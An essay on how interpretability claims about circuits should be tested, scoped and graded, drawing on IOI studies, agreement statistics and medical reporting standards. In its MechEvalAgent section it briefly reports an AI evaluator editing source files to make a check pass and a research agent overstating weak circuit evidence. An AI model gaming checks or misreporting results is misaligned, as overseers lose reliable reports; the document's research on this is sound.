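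Other researchers are often better placed to suggest a strong rival explanation, especially if they believe in it. Lan and colleagues' proposed reviewing platform would let them post alternatives and small counter-experiments after publication. But the platform would still miss explanations that no one has thought of. Neither of the first two groups could have been expected to list the explanation that later reconciled theirs, though the first group could have said that it had not worked out how the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

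Close rivals also take a lot of work to exclude. For the claims about sets of heads, He and colleagues found that the number of trials needed rises with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the required threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a set that succeeds 91% of the time takes roughly 25 times as many trials to certify as one that succeeds 95% of the time. The demand on researchers' time can be an even greater burden. Stander and colleagues report that understanding why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones took extensive effort, and the third paper appeared 20 months after the first. The disagreement concerned a network with one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs.

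Some strong tests take little extra work. The clock with 53 hours needed only another set of small networks, because the researchers already had the interventions. For such a test, researchers repeat an experiment in a case where the favoured explanation cannot be true and see whether the result changes. This is harder with a large language model, because they rarely know which mechanisms it lacks. They could start by building small transformers that solve the same task in a different way.

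A reasonable minimum would be to have authors name the strongest rival explanation they know and mark which of their results it also predicts, as in the table for the permutation networks. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require a new study. Readers can also easily spot a weak rival, because it predicts hardly any of the results.

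## How should a paper state the scope of its claim?

Ruling out rival explanations for one network doesn't show that the surviving explanation holds elsewhere. A scope declaration lists the models, inputs, methods and level of description that the claim covers. Changing any of these can change the result, including some that most readers would consider technical details.

### The ablation method is part of the claim

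Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when they switch off part of a network, such as whether to switch off whole heads or single connections, and what values to put in their place. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. Miller and colleagues then varied the test behind the 87% score of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

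| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections outside the circuit instead of switching off heads | Rises well above 100% |
| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Falls |
| Switch heads off at every token, even where the circuit includes them only at some | Falls |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Rises |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Rises |

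The first change matters most because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by switching off heads. In their test, two heads in the circuit could still exchange information through a connection outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the average score rose to nearly 150%, according to their blog post of the same title. The circuit as described therefore matches the model less closely than the one Wang and colleagues tested.

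Mechanistic Validity cites Miller and colleagues for the claim that the 87% falls below 50% under other methods, but the text of their paper gives no such figure. The text does mention scores above 100% and below 0%, so a fall below 50% is possible, but a safer summary is that the score can move far in either direction. Mechanistic Validity also misreads the 87% as the damage from removing the circuit, when it is the performance that the circuit retains.

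The ablation partly defines the task, so researchers can't solve this problem by agreeing on the correct one. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small has to work out that a name comes next and then choose the right name. If researchers set the outputs of the heads outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to do both. If they instead replace those outputs with averages from similar sentences, the averages already contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose the name.

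Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under the zeroing method, even though the network is fully known.

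The choice matters in larger models too. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports 12 circuits from several model families that all scored at least 0.91 when tested by patching. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero instead gave scores from 0.24 to 1.00.

### How much can reasonable settings change the conclusion?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven settings at once, including the search objective, the ablation, the metric and the sample of prompts, using only options from published implementations. Mahale ran the combinations on IOI in GPT-2 small and used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate and its size. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

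This figure exaggerates how often two careful analysts would disagree, because about a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got the answer right only about half the time. Mahale also calls the two most common statements contradictory, because the behaviour comes from a large circuit mostly in early layers in one, and from a small circuit mostly in late layers in the other. But both could describe parts of one mechanism, since GPT-2 small detects the repeated name in earlier layers and writes the answer in later ones.

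A fairer comparison includes only circuits of the same size and considers only which layers dominate. The dominant layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. Fixing the metric, the most influential setting, reduced the original 73.2% only to 59.4%, so an author who states only the metric leaves out most of what the result depends on.

Mahale proposes that authors list the settings a competent analyst could defend and report what share of them support the most common conclusion. Readers would learn more from this share than from a description of the one combination the author used, although calculating it takes far more computing. For IOI, the share was 41.1%, while the loosest standard Mahale set in advance required 80%.

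### Which inputs does the claim cover?

Rewording a prompt can change the circuit that researchers find. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each sentence in a task where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many connections, but circuits from different groups shared almost none. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) recommends sorting examples by how the model seems to process them before looking for a circuit, because a single circuit for the whole task can average several mechanisms together.

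Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words that were rare or common in the training data. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for different word frequencies. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An author who finds a new circuit on new prompts should therefore test the old and new circuits on each other's prompts before claiming to have found a second mechanism.

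Some of the variation comes from the search method, and researchers should fix it rather than report it as a limit on the claim. Wu, Tonin and Cevher developed a method whose circuits change less, or at least no more, with a new sample of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between repeated runs of its method on an image task.

A paper should also state whether its claim is about the average input or every input. Miller and colleagues found that few individual IOI sentences score close to 100%, and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found ordinary sentences from the original task on which the circuit and the full model behave differently. An author who has tested only averages should say so.

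### Which models and training runs?

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested how far mechanistic claims carry over between 50 trained versions of one model of the fruit fly's visual system. All 50 have the same wiring, taken from a map of the fly's brain, and all learned to estimate motion in video. They learned different values for 734 adjustable parameters.

Silencing T4 and T5, cells that detect motion in real flies, nearly abolished the tested behaviour in 40 of the models, which then reproduced the original direction of motion on at most two of eight clips. Two other models still reproduced it on six. Dhawan then searched each model for a small set of cell types that would keep T4 and T5 responding to roughly the same directions as before. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models.

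Neither result proves that the models use different mechanisms. Silencing T4 and T5 also removes eight of the 34 cell types that the model's output stage reads, and a failed search doesn't mean no suitable set exists. But a researcher who studied only one of the 50 models could easily have reported that T4 and T5 are indispensable, or that they are not.

The type of intervention also mattered here. Dhawan used a fast approximation to predict the effect of replacing each connection's signal with an average, then measured the actual effects. The predictions matched the measurements well (rank correlation 0.87) when the approximation also used averages, but poorly (0.13) when it used zeros. Dhawan concludes that authors should state the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which a claim holds.

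Some claims hold more widely. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the IOI task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

To test whether the procedure had also changed, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the heads that were supposed to feed it. For example, they disrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and compared the damage with the effect of disrupting every earlier head. The proposed heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the scores stayed stable for the rest of training. The procedure was also similar across model sizes, although the smallest model did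 not use duplicate token heads.

A claim about the steps therefore remained true after changes that would have falsified a claim about particular heads. But Tigges and colleagues note that all the models came from one family and that harder tasks might have more varied solutions.

### Heads, connections or features?

Whether a circuit is defined by connections or by whole components can affect its score as much as the choice of model. Makou and colleagues tested their circuits once with only the selected connections and once with every outgoing connection from the components involved. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. An author who describes a small set of connections but tests it the second way reports the score of a much larger circuit.

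Units also differ in how well they replicate. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes circuits in Gemma-2-2B whose connections overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers drew new examples. The directions for steering the model's behaviour that they built from each circuit's features were nearly the same both times (cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97). For sparse autoencoders, replication seems to depend on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched between training runs with a dictionary of 15 features, and cites about 30% for large dictionaries.

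Hu and colleagues advise treating the unit as a hypothesis. A paper can follow this advice by naming the unit in its scope declaration and stating whether the result also holds for a neighbouring unit, such as connections if the claim is about heads.

### Level inflation

Researchers can describe a network at three levels: what it computes, by which steps, and in which parts. Mechanistic Validity calls reporting a finding about the parts as one about the steps "level inflation". *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, also from Mechanistic Validity, describes how this can happen within three sentences. A patching experiment gives a list of heads, the authors name the heads after what they appear to do, and the paper then says that the model "computes" the task through them.

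A circuit's components can carry over to new prompts even when the description of its algorithm does not. In 2024, researchers tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts changed to mention the indirect object's name two or three times. The circuits they found used all the same heads as the original IOI circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its connections. But the original algorithm discards any name that occurs twice, so it would have no name left to output on these prompts.

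Mechanistic Validity contradicts itself about whether the original IOI paper claimed a higher level than its evidence supports. Its case study first accepts that the evidence matches a claim about steps, then says there is no valid evidence for one. The second verdict relies on a rule that ablation can never support a claim about steps. That rule is too strict, because Tigges and colleagues used targeted interventions to test whether each step depended on the one before it, which a drop in the final score alone would not have shown.

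### A declaration for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' claim, with its limits included, might read:

> In GPT-2 small, on two-name sentences from 15 templates, 26 attention heads produce an average logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the whole model. We measured this with the MLPs on and every other head fixed at its average output on sentences with three different names. Other ablations give different scores. The claim covers heads but not the connections between them. Further experiments support a three-step account (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other), but do not show that it is complete or that no other set of heads would do as well. We make no claim about other models, ordinary text, the model's mistakes or sentences that repeat both names.

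An author who accepted this declaration would have to give up several natural ways of describing the result.

| Sentence the declaration forbids | Reason | Permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| "Language models use 26 heads to identify indirect objects." | The claim covers one model | "In GPT-2 small, 26 heads produce most of the preference for the indirect object on the tested sentences." |
| "The circuit explains 87% of the behaviour." | The figure compares two averages under one ablation | "The circuit keeps 87% of the average logit difference under mean ablation." |
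| "This is the circuit for indirect object identification." | Other sets of heads may do as well | "This is a circuit for the task, found by patching." |
| "GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name." | The steps may be incomplete and fail on some sentences | "On these templates, the evidence supports a procedure that discards the repeated name." |

To earn Mechanistic Validity's highest grade, authors have to find where the mechanism stops working, and a list of what they tested does not show this. The site gives the example of a mechanism for modular addition that fails on multiplication. This is a weak test, because a network trained only to add would fail at multiplication whatever its mechanism. Sentences that repeat both names are a better test for IOI, because the proposed procedure depends on only one name being repeated.

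### Can a claim be too narrow to use?

The IOI declaration is easy to defend, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust a deployed model, because developers often keep training such models and users write prompts that fit no template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that it may be impossible to find a circuit for a whole task because people can phrase the task in countless ways. If so, researchers who steer a model through a known circuit cannot reliably predict how it will behave on a new phrasing.

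Mahale points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". An account of 26 heads on 15 templates is far from general, and an account worded broadly enough to satisfy the requirement would go beyond the evidence.

Authors can reduce this problem by stating their claim at a level of description where the result is stable. A claim about the three steps would have been more useful to someone studying Pythia than a list of heads in GPT-2 small, and Tigges and colleagues could test it there. Authors can also state both the scope they tested and a wider one where they expect the claim to hold, along with a prediction whose failure would show the wider claim to be wrong. Readers could then use the wider claim as a hypothesis without mistaking it for a result.

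Percentages can also help if readers know what they are percentages of. In Mechanistic Validity's example, researchers described copy suppression as the "main role" of a head in GPT-2 small after finding that it accounted for 76.9% of the head's impact on a set of test prompts. Mechanistic Validity objects that the other 23.1% is unexplained, but 76.9% is enough for a main role in the ordinary sense. It matters more whether the test prompts resemble the text for which people want to understand the head's behavior.

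### Do the limits survive into titles, abstracts and citations?

Authors often keep the limits in the abstract but drop them from the title. Mahale's full title says that circuit-level evidence "does not survive" reasonable changes of method, but the last sentence of the abstract says the study covers one model and one task. In their abstract, Makou and colleagues name the models and tasks and list what they did not test. Dhawan includes the limits in both the title and the abstract.

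Tigges and colleagues' paper is the clearest example of a scope limit missing from the title and abstract. The title refers to language models in general, and the abstract gives the range of model sizes but does not mention that all the models belong to the Pythia family. The researchers say only in the body that they cannot tell whether their results apply to other families.

Hu and colleagues cite the paper, along with one other, as evidence that the algorithms in circuits stay relatively consistent across training, tasks and model scale. They don't mention that the result is limited to Pythia, even though their own paper is about what researchers can legitimately infer from such experiments. A few papers can't show how common this omission is, but the cited paper could have named the model family in its abstract by adding one word.

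## Would two graders give the same claim the same grade?

Every scheme for grading claims leaves some decisions to judgement, such as whether a rival explanation is serious or whether a title goes beyond the declared scope. If competent graders often decide differently, a grade depends as much on the grader as on the claim. Grades can differ even within one project. Mechanistic Validity places several claims in one tier on one page and in a different tier on another.

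### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck, so the share of claims on which they agree makes them look more reliable than they are. Cohen's kappa, which Lin and Liu used for their coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders read the same 100 claims, and each puts 80 in tier 2 and 20 in tier 3. They put the same 70 claims in tier 2 and the same 10 in tier 3, so their observed agreement is 0.80. If they had assigned grades at random in the same proportions, their expected agreement would have been (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68.

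kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each grader had instead split the claims evenly between the two tiers, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. So a high percentage is least impressive when most claims get the same grade. This is likely in interpretability, where Mechanistic Validity puts seven of its 13 claims in tier 2.

Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between tiers 1 and 5 the same as one between tiers 2 and 3, although weighted versions fix this. Kappa is also uninformative if one grader gives every claim the same grade, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement.

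### How well do GRADE raters agree?

In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had pairs of raters independently apply GRADE, the medical scale for certainty of evidence, to three systematic reviews. All the raters had read the guidance and had at least four years' experience with systematic reviews. The table gives kappas, or percentage agreement where at least one rater gave the same rating every time.

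| Judgement | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Rotator cuff tears (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Hartling and colleagues used a convention in which 0.44 is "moderate" agreement and 0.18 is "slight". Agreement in the interpretability audits was no worse. Kappas between Lin and Liu's two coders ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, and the alphas for Joshi and colleagues' seven language models were 0.56 and 0.66.

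In two of the reviews, the raters agreed well on inconsistency, which they could often judge from a statistic. They generally called results inconsistent if more than 50% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce, and consistent if less than 20% was. They disagreed more when nobody had pooled the studies, which left them without that statistic.

Raters agreed poorly on imprecision in all three reviews. To judge it, they needed to know how large a difference would matter to patients, and some areas of medicine have no accepted answer. Raters using Core GRADE are now supposed to decide what claim they are rating before they judge imprecision, which should reduce this disagreement.

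Some differences in the overall grade had little to do with the evidence. Some raters thought any evidence deserved at least "low" and kept "very low" for questions nobody had studied, while others used "very low" more freely. *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) was meant to make ratings more uniform by having raters extract a set list of data before judging anything.

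Mechanistic Validity would probably show the same pattern, with graders agreeing on some criteria more than others. Two graders checking whether two circuits overlap by at least 0.5 will calculate the same number, but they could easily disagree about whether an effect is large enough to matter, because interpretability has no accepted threshold either.

### Does it help to grade in pairs?

Review teams often have two people rate the evidence separately and then settle their differences. *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* used this method and reported 94% agreement on the quality of the evidence, with a kappa of 0.85. Its fixed rule for turning the number and severity of problems into a grade may have helped. But colleagues on one review can also share habits that another team would not.

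*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers a better test of discussion, because it compared people who had not talked to each other. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the members of the other pair.

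Researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly better than a coin toss, and 49% of the time afterwards. Among judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, the rise could be due to chance. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and strong confidence for their best labels, but their results provide no evidence that discussion alone makes a typical judgement more reproducible.

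Discussion did catch plain mistakes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal, so it is still worthwhile. But two people who agree on a grade after talking may not choose the same grade as another two people would, so a study of a grading scheme should compare grades given separately by different people or different pairs.

### An agreement study for interpretability

Nobody seems to have measured agreement on any tier scheme for interpretability claims. A first study would take little work, since Mechanistic Validity has already described its 13 claims and two outsiders could grade them from the original papers. But 13 claims are too few to estimate agreement precisely. If both graders used each tier as often as the developers do, they would agree on about 37% of the claims by chance. Agreement on nine of the 13 would then give a kappa of 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly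 0.1 to 0.9.

The weakest-link rule makes agreement harder because one disputed judgement can decide the whole grade. Two graders who agree about every experiment on induction heads could still grade the claim differently, one at tier 4 and the other at tier 2, if only one of them excuses a single untested criterion.

Graders can also agree and be wrong, because two people who read the same paper lack the same information. For example, neither can tell from the text whether the code computes what the paper describes.

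### Checking the text

Lan and colleagues' language-model checker has this limitation because it ticks a guideline whenever the written explanation gives clear evidence for it. It ticked eight guidelines for their toy explanation of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, including sufficiency, necessity, tests on held-out data and comparisons with null baselines.

The scorecard gives a tick for null baselines if the explanation convincingly describes a comparison with one, even if the researchers ran it badly or not at all. It also gives a tick for claiming a minimal or sparse circuit, so an author who makes a more modest claim loses a tick. Adding up the ticks would therefore reward authors for mentioning the right tests and claiming more.

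A fixed prompt would not guarantee consistent grades across models either, as Joshi and colleagues found when seven models scored the same claims.

### Rerunning the experiments

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that checks interpretability research by running it. MechEvalAgent, as they call it, consists of several AI agents that work through a list of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

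- Coherence: do the conclusions match the recorded results, and does the code carry out the stated plan?
- Reproducibility: does the code run correctly, and does an independent rerun give the same results?
- Generalisability: do the findings hold for another model, new data or a related method?

The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the published conclusion. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

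Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects. An AI research agent had produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by investigating open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were repositories from human researchers, including the one for the fact-editing method ROME. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

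Those rates do not mean that 90% of interpretability findings are irreproducible. A project counted toward the rates if it failed a single check, and a check passed only if it passed in all three runs of the system. Many failures were missing packages or programming errors that the research agent fixed a few lines later. Two-thirds of the projects were also machine-made.

In one replication of the IOI work, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it scored the wrong name higher on average. In another project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper.

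### Agreement between the system and people

Three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, one person per project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the checks in every area. The human graders found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that the graders had missed.

The human reviewers and the system found 138 different failures between them, but both found only 67 of these (49%). The overall agreement is higher because it includes all the checks that both marked as passed, and Bai and colleagues do not correct it for chance. Each project had only one human reviewer, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed more often. The comparison was also uneven, because the system had three chances to find each failure.

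Some of the extra failures reflect different readings of the checklist. For instance, only the system objected when code repeated the same block for new inputs. In other cases, the system had better information. A reviewer criticised one project for switching to a larger model without justification, but the code showed that the switch happened only when the first model failed to load. People also caught some errors that the system missed. For example, one report presented a figure from a single task as an average over several.

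The evaluator's agreement with the reviewers fell sharply, to about 45% on average, when it could read only the report or could read the code but not run it. Part of that drop comes from the test's design, because an evaluator that can't run code has little basis for judging whether the code runs. But the evaluator also marked too many checks as failed, so a grader who sees only the paper may be too harsh as well as too trusting.

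The system took under 30 minutes to check most machine-made projects and about an hour to check a human-written repository, which took a person more than three hours. It still needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes violated its instructions by editing the source files to justify a pass, until the researchers restricted its access.

### What a rerun cannot grade

A rerun can supply many of the facts a grade depends on, such as whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing random components. In one of the 20 machine-made projects, removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Under Mechanistic Validity's rules, that result would keep the claim in tier 1 regardless of what was written in the report.

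Interpretation is harder to check this way. If MechEvalAgent had rerun the two papers on permutation networks, it would probably have reproduced both sets of results, because the groups disagreed about what their results meant. The generalisability checks can also conflict with scope declarations. If a paper claims only that 26 heads do a job in GPT-2 small, the claim isn't false just because the finding fails to carry over to another model. A grader should count that failure against the claim only if the claim covers other models.

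### Can AI systems judge the rest?

Language models also judged the proposals that researchers scored for Baig and colleagues. For each of 92 pairs, the models had to pick the proposal that a researcher preferred. The pairs were limited to those where the researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

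Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the proposals, even though they ranked among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The test is only loosely related to grading. It compares a model's choice between two plans with the choice an experienced person would make. That person's choice depends on what they think is important and likely to work, so a model that disagrees is not necessarily wrong. A grader checks whether a finished study meets stated conditions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with conference reviewers' soundness scores, but a proposal has no results to compare with its conclusions.

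The weak scores on proposals therefore don't show that AI systems would be poor graders. MechEvalAgent's results are more relevant because it applied fixed criteria to finished interpretability work. The weak scores are still a reason for caution about the least specific criteria, such as whether a description of a circuit suits the evidence. Because order can affect a model's grades, an easy precaution is to have it grade the same claim several times with the material arranged differently and discard any grade that changes.

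Bai and colleagues propose that machines rerun the experiments while people judge novelty, contribution and framing. In a grading scheme, software could calculate the effect sizes, overlaps and comparisons with random components, and two people could separately judge the criteria that calculation can't settle. If their grades differ, publishing both with their reasons would be more honest than negotiating a single grade.

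## Have such standards reduced overclaiming in other fields?

Grades and checklists reduce overclaiming only if they change how authors write. Medicine has had reporting standards since the 1990s, and biology, psychology and economics have since adopted their own rules, so there is some evidence on whether this happens.

The evidence covers three outcomes: fuller descriptions of methods, better studies, and conclusions that match the results more closely. Only the last directly reduces overclaiming, and each can occur without the others. For example, a report on a drug trial can describe exactly how staff assigned patients to treatments, even if they used a bad method, and still recommend a drug that did no better than a placebo.

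### Checklists for clinical trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first published in 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations that covered 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Of those five, the largest difference for a single item was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

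None of the evaluations was randomised. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract better-organised researchers, which would make the checklist look more effective than it is. Three of the review's five authors sit on CONSORT's executive. But endorsement is a weak intervention. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* notes that it usually consists of a statement in the journal's instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues could not find out which editors checked whether authors had complied. Enforcing the checklist might have a larger effect. The review covers only the 1996 and 2001 versions of the checklist, so its results may not apply to the 2010 and 2025 revisions.

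### A randomised test of a checklist

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a similar checklist for animal research, called ARRIVE, in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete the checklist and give the page on which each item appeared, while the other group went through the normal process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the experiment. Trained assessors then scored the 672 accepted papers without knowing which group each came from.

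| What the paper reported | Normal process | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of relevant items | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Husbandry, such as diet, light and temperature | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| A sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Blinded assessment of outcomes | 18.8% | 19.2% |

No paper in either group reported everything on the checklist, and reporting improved significantly for only one of its 38 items, husbandry. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no effect if nobody checks compliance.

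That may be slightly too pessimistic. Reporting was at least marginally better in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items, and the trial was designed to detect only large improvements in individual items. Hair and colleagues did not formally test the increase in reports of random assignment, but a simple calculation gives a p-value of about 0.001. Because this comparison was unplanned and one of many, it is only weak evidence that the checklist helped.

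A checklist applied after an experiment can improve the description of the study but not the study itself. Authors can easily add the animals' diet to a finished manuscript, but they can't add blinding that never happened, and they may be reluctant to admit that they didn't blind the study.

*PLOS ONE* staff never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist. Hair and colleagues contrast this with ten *Nature* journals that made authors complete a checklist when they first revised a paper. Reporting improved significantly more in those journals than in comparison journals, although the study that found this was not randomised.

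### When journals require the data

MIAME is the minimum information standard for microarray experiments. In 2002, its developers persuaded leading journals to require it, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* adds that the *Nature* journals required authors to deposit their data in a public repository before submitting a paper.

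In 2009, Ioannidis and colleagues had teams of analysts try to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 microarray papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. The analysts reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies, but could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were unavailable. The journal had evidently published papers that did not meet its own requirement. The study did not compare these papers with any from before 2002, so the requirement may still have helped.

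Compliance can also be poor many years after a standard appears. *MicroRNA biomarkers of type 2 diabetes* assessed the studies it reviewed mainly against MIAME and found that 85% did not report their raw hybridisation data, the basic measurements from the array.

Authors who share complete data can still choose which findings to emphasise. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* reanalysed six studies of gene activity and listed the genes that stood out most. The original papers had named only four of these genes directly, though many of the others appeared in supplementary tables. The reanalysis notes that existing standards cover how authors report their data processing, but not which results they should present. Interpretability researchers could likewise release all their code and still highlight the one task on which their circuit did well.

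### Conclusions that the results don't support

The closest equivalent of overclaiming in medical research is "spin". *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as presenting a neutral or negative outcome so that it seems favourable. Researchers usually look for spin in trials that found no significant difference in their primary outcome, the main result the trial was set up to measure. If the abstract of such a trial still calls the treatment effective, it clearly goes beyond the evidence.

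Boutron and colleagues (2010), whose study NEJM Clinician summarises, examined 72 such trials published in December 2006 and found spin in 18% of titles, 58% of abstract conclusions and 50% of main-text conclusions. Later studies suggest spin remains common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found it in 57% of 93 abstracts, and Hamdan and colleagues found it in 53% of 66. Because the studies cover different specialties, they don't show whether spin has become more or less common.

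These trials were published long after CONSORT, whose checklist has explicitly included an interpretation consistent with the results since 2010. Hamdan and colleagues included only publicly registered trials. So neither a checklist nor registration was enough to prevent spin, although either may have made it rarer. Declaring a primary outcome in advance makes spin easier to detect, because readers know which result should have determined the conclusion.

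Spin also affects readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, researchers randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial abstract with or without spin. None of the trials had found a significant difference in their primary outcome. Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

Ghannad and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the conclusions of abstracts, the sentences most likely to contain it. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* reports that the intervention had no significant effect. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it is the most direct test so far of whether journals can make authors' conclusions match their results, and it found no evidence that they can.

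Peer review does not reliably correct the problem either. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed spin in nearly 80% of the papers and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin. An interpretability reviewer who wants a more exciting account of a circuit could likewise lead authors to overstate their findings.

### Declaring the outcome in advance

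Trial registration constrains researchers before they write up their results. They name their primary outcome in a public registry, so they cannot measure ten outcomes and later present the most favourable one as the purpose of the trial.

The best-known evidence that such standards matter comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit in the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

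Since every registered trial was also more recent, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Routine heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot conclude that registration caused the change. Their definition of registration also weakens the link, because it included any trial registered before publication, even if the researchers had already collected their data. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000.

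In support of their explanation, 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit in some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

### Deciding to publish before the results

Registered Reports go further than registration because reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. Authors then have less reason to exaggerate, because a negative result will not prevent publication.

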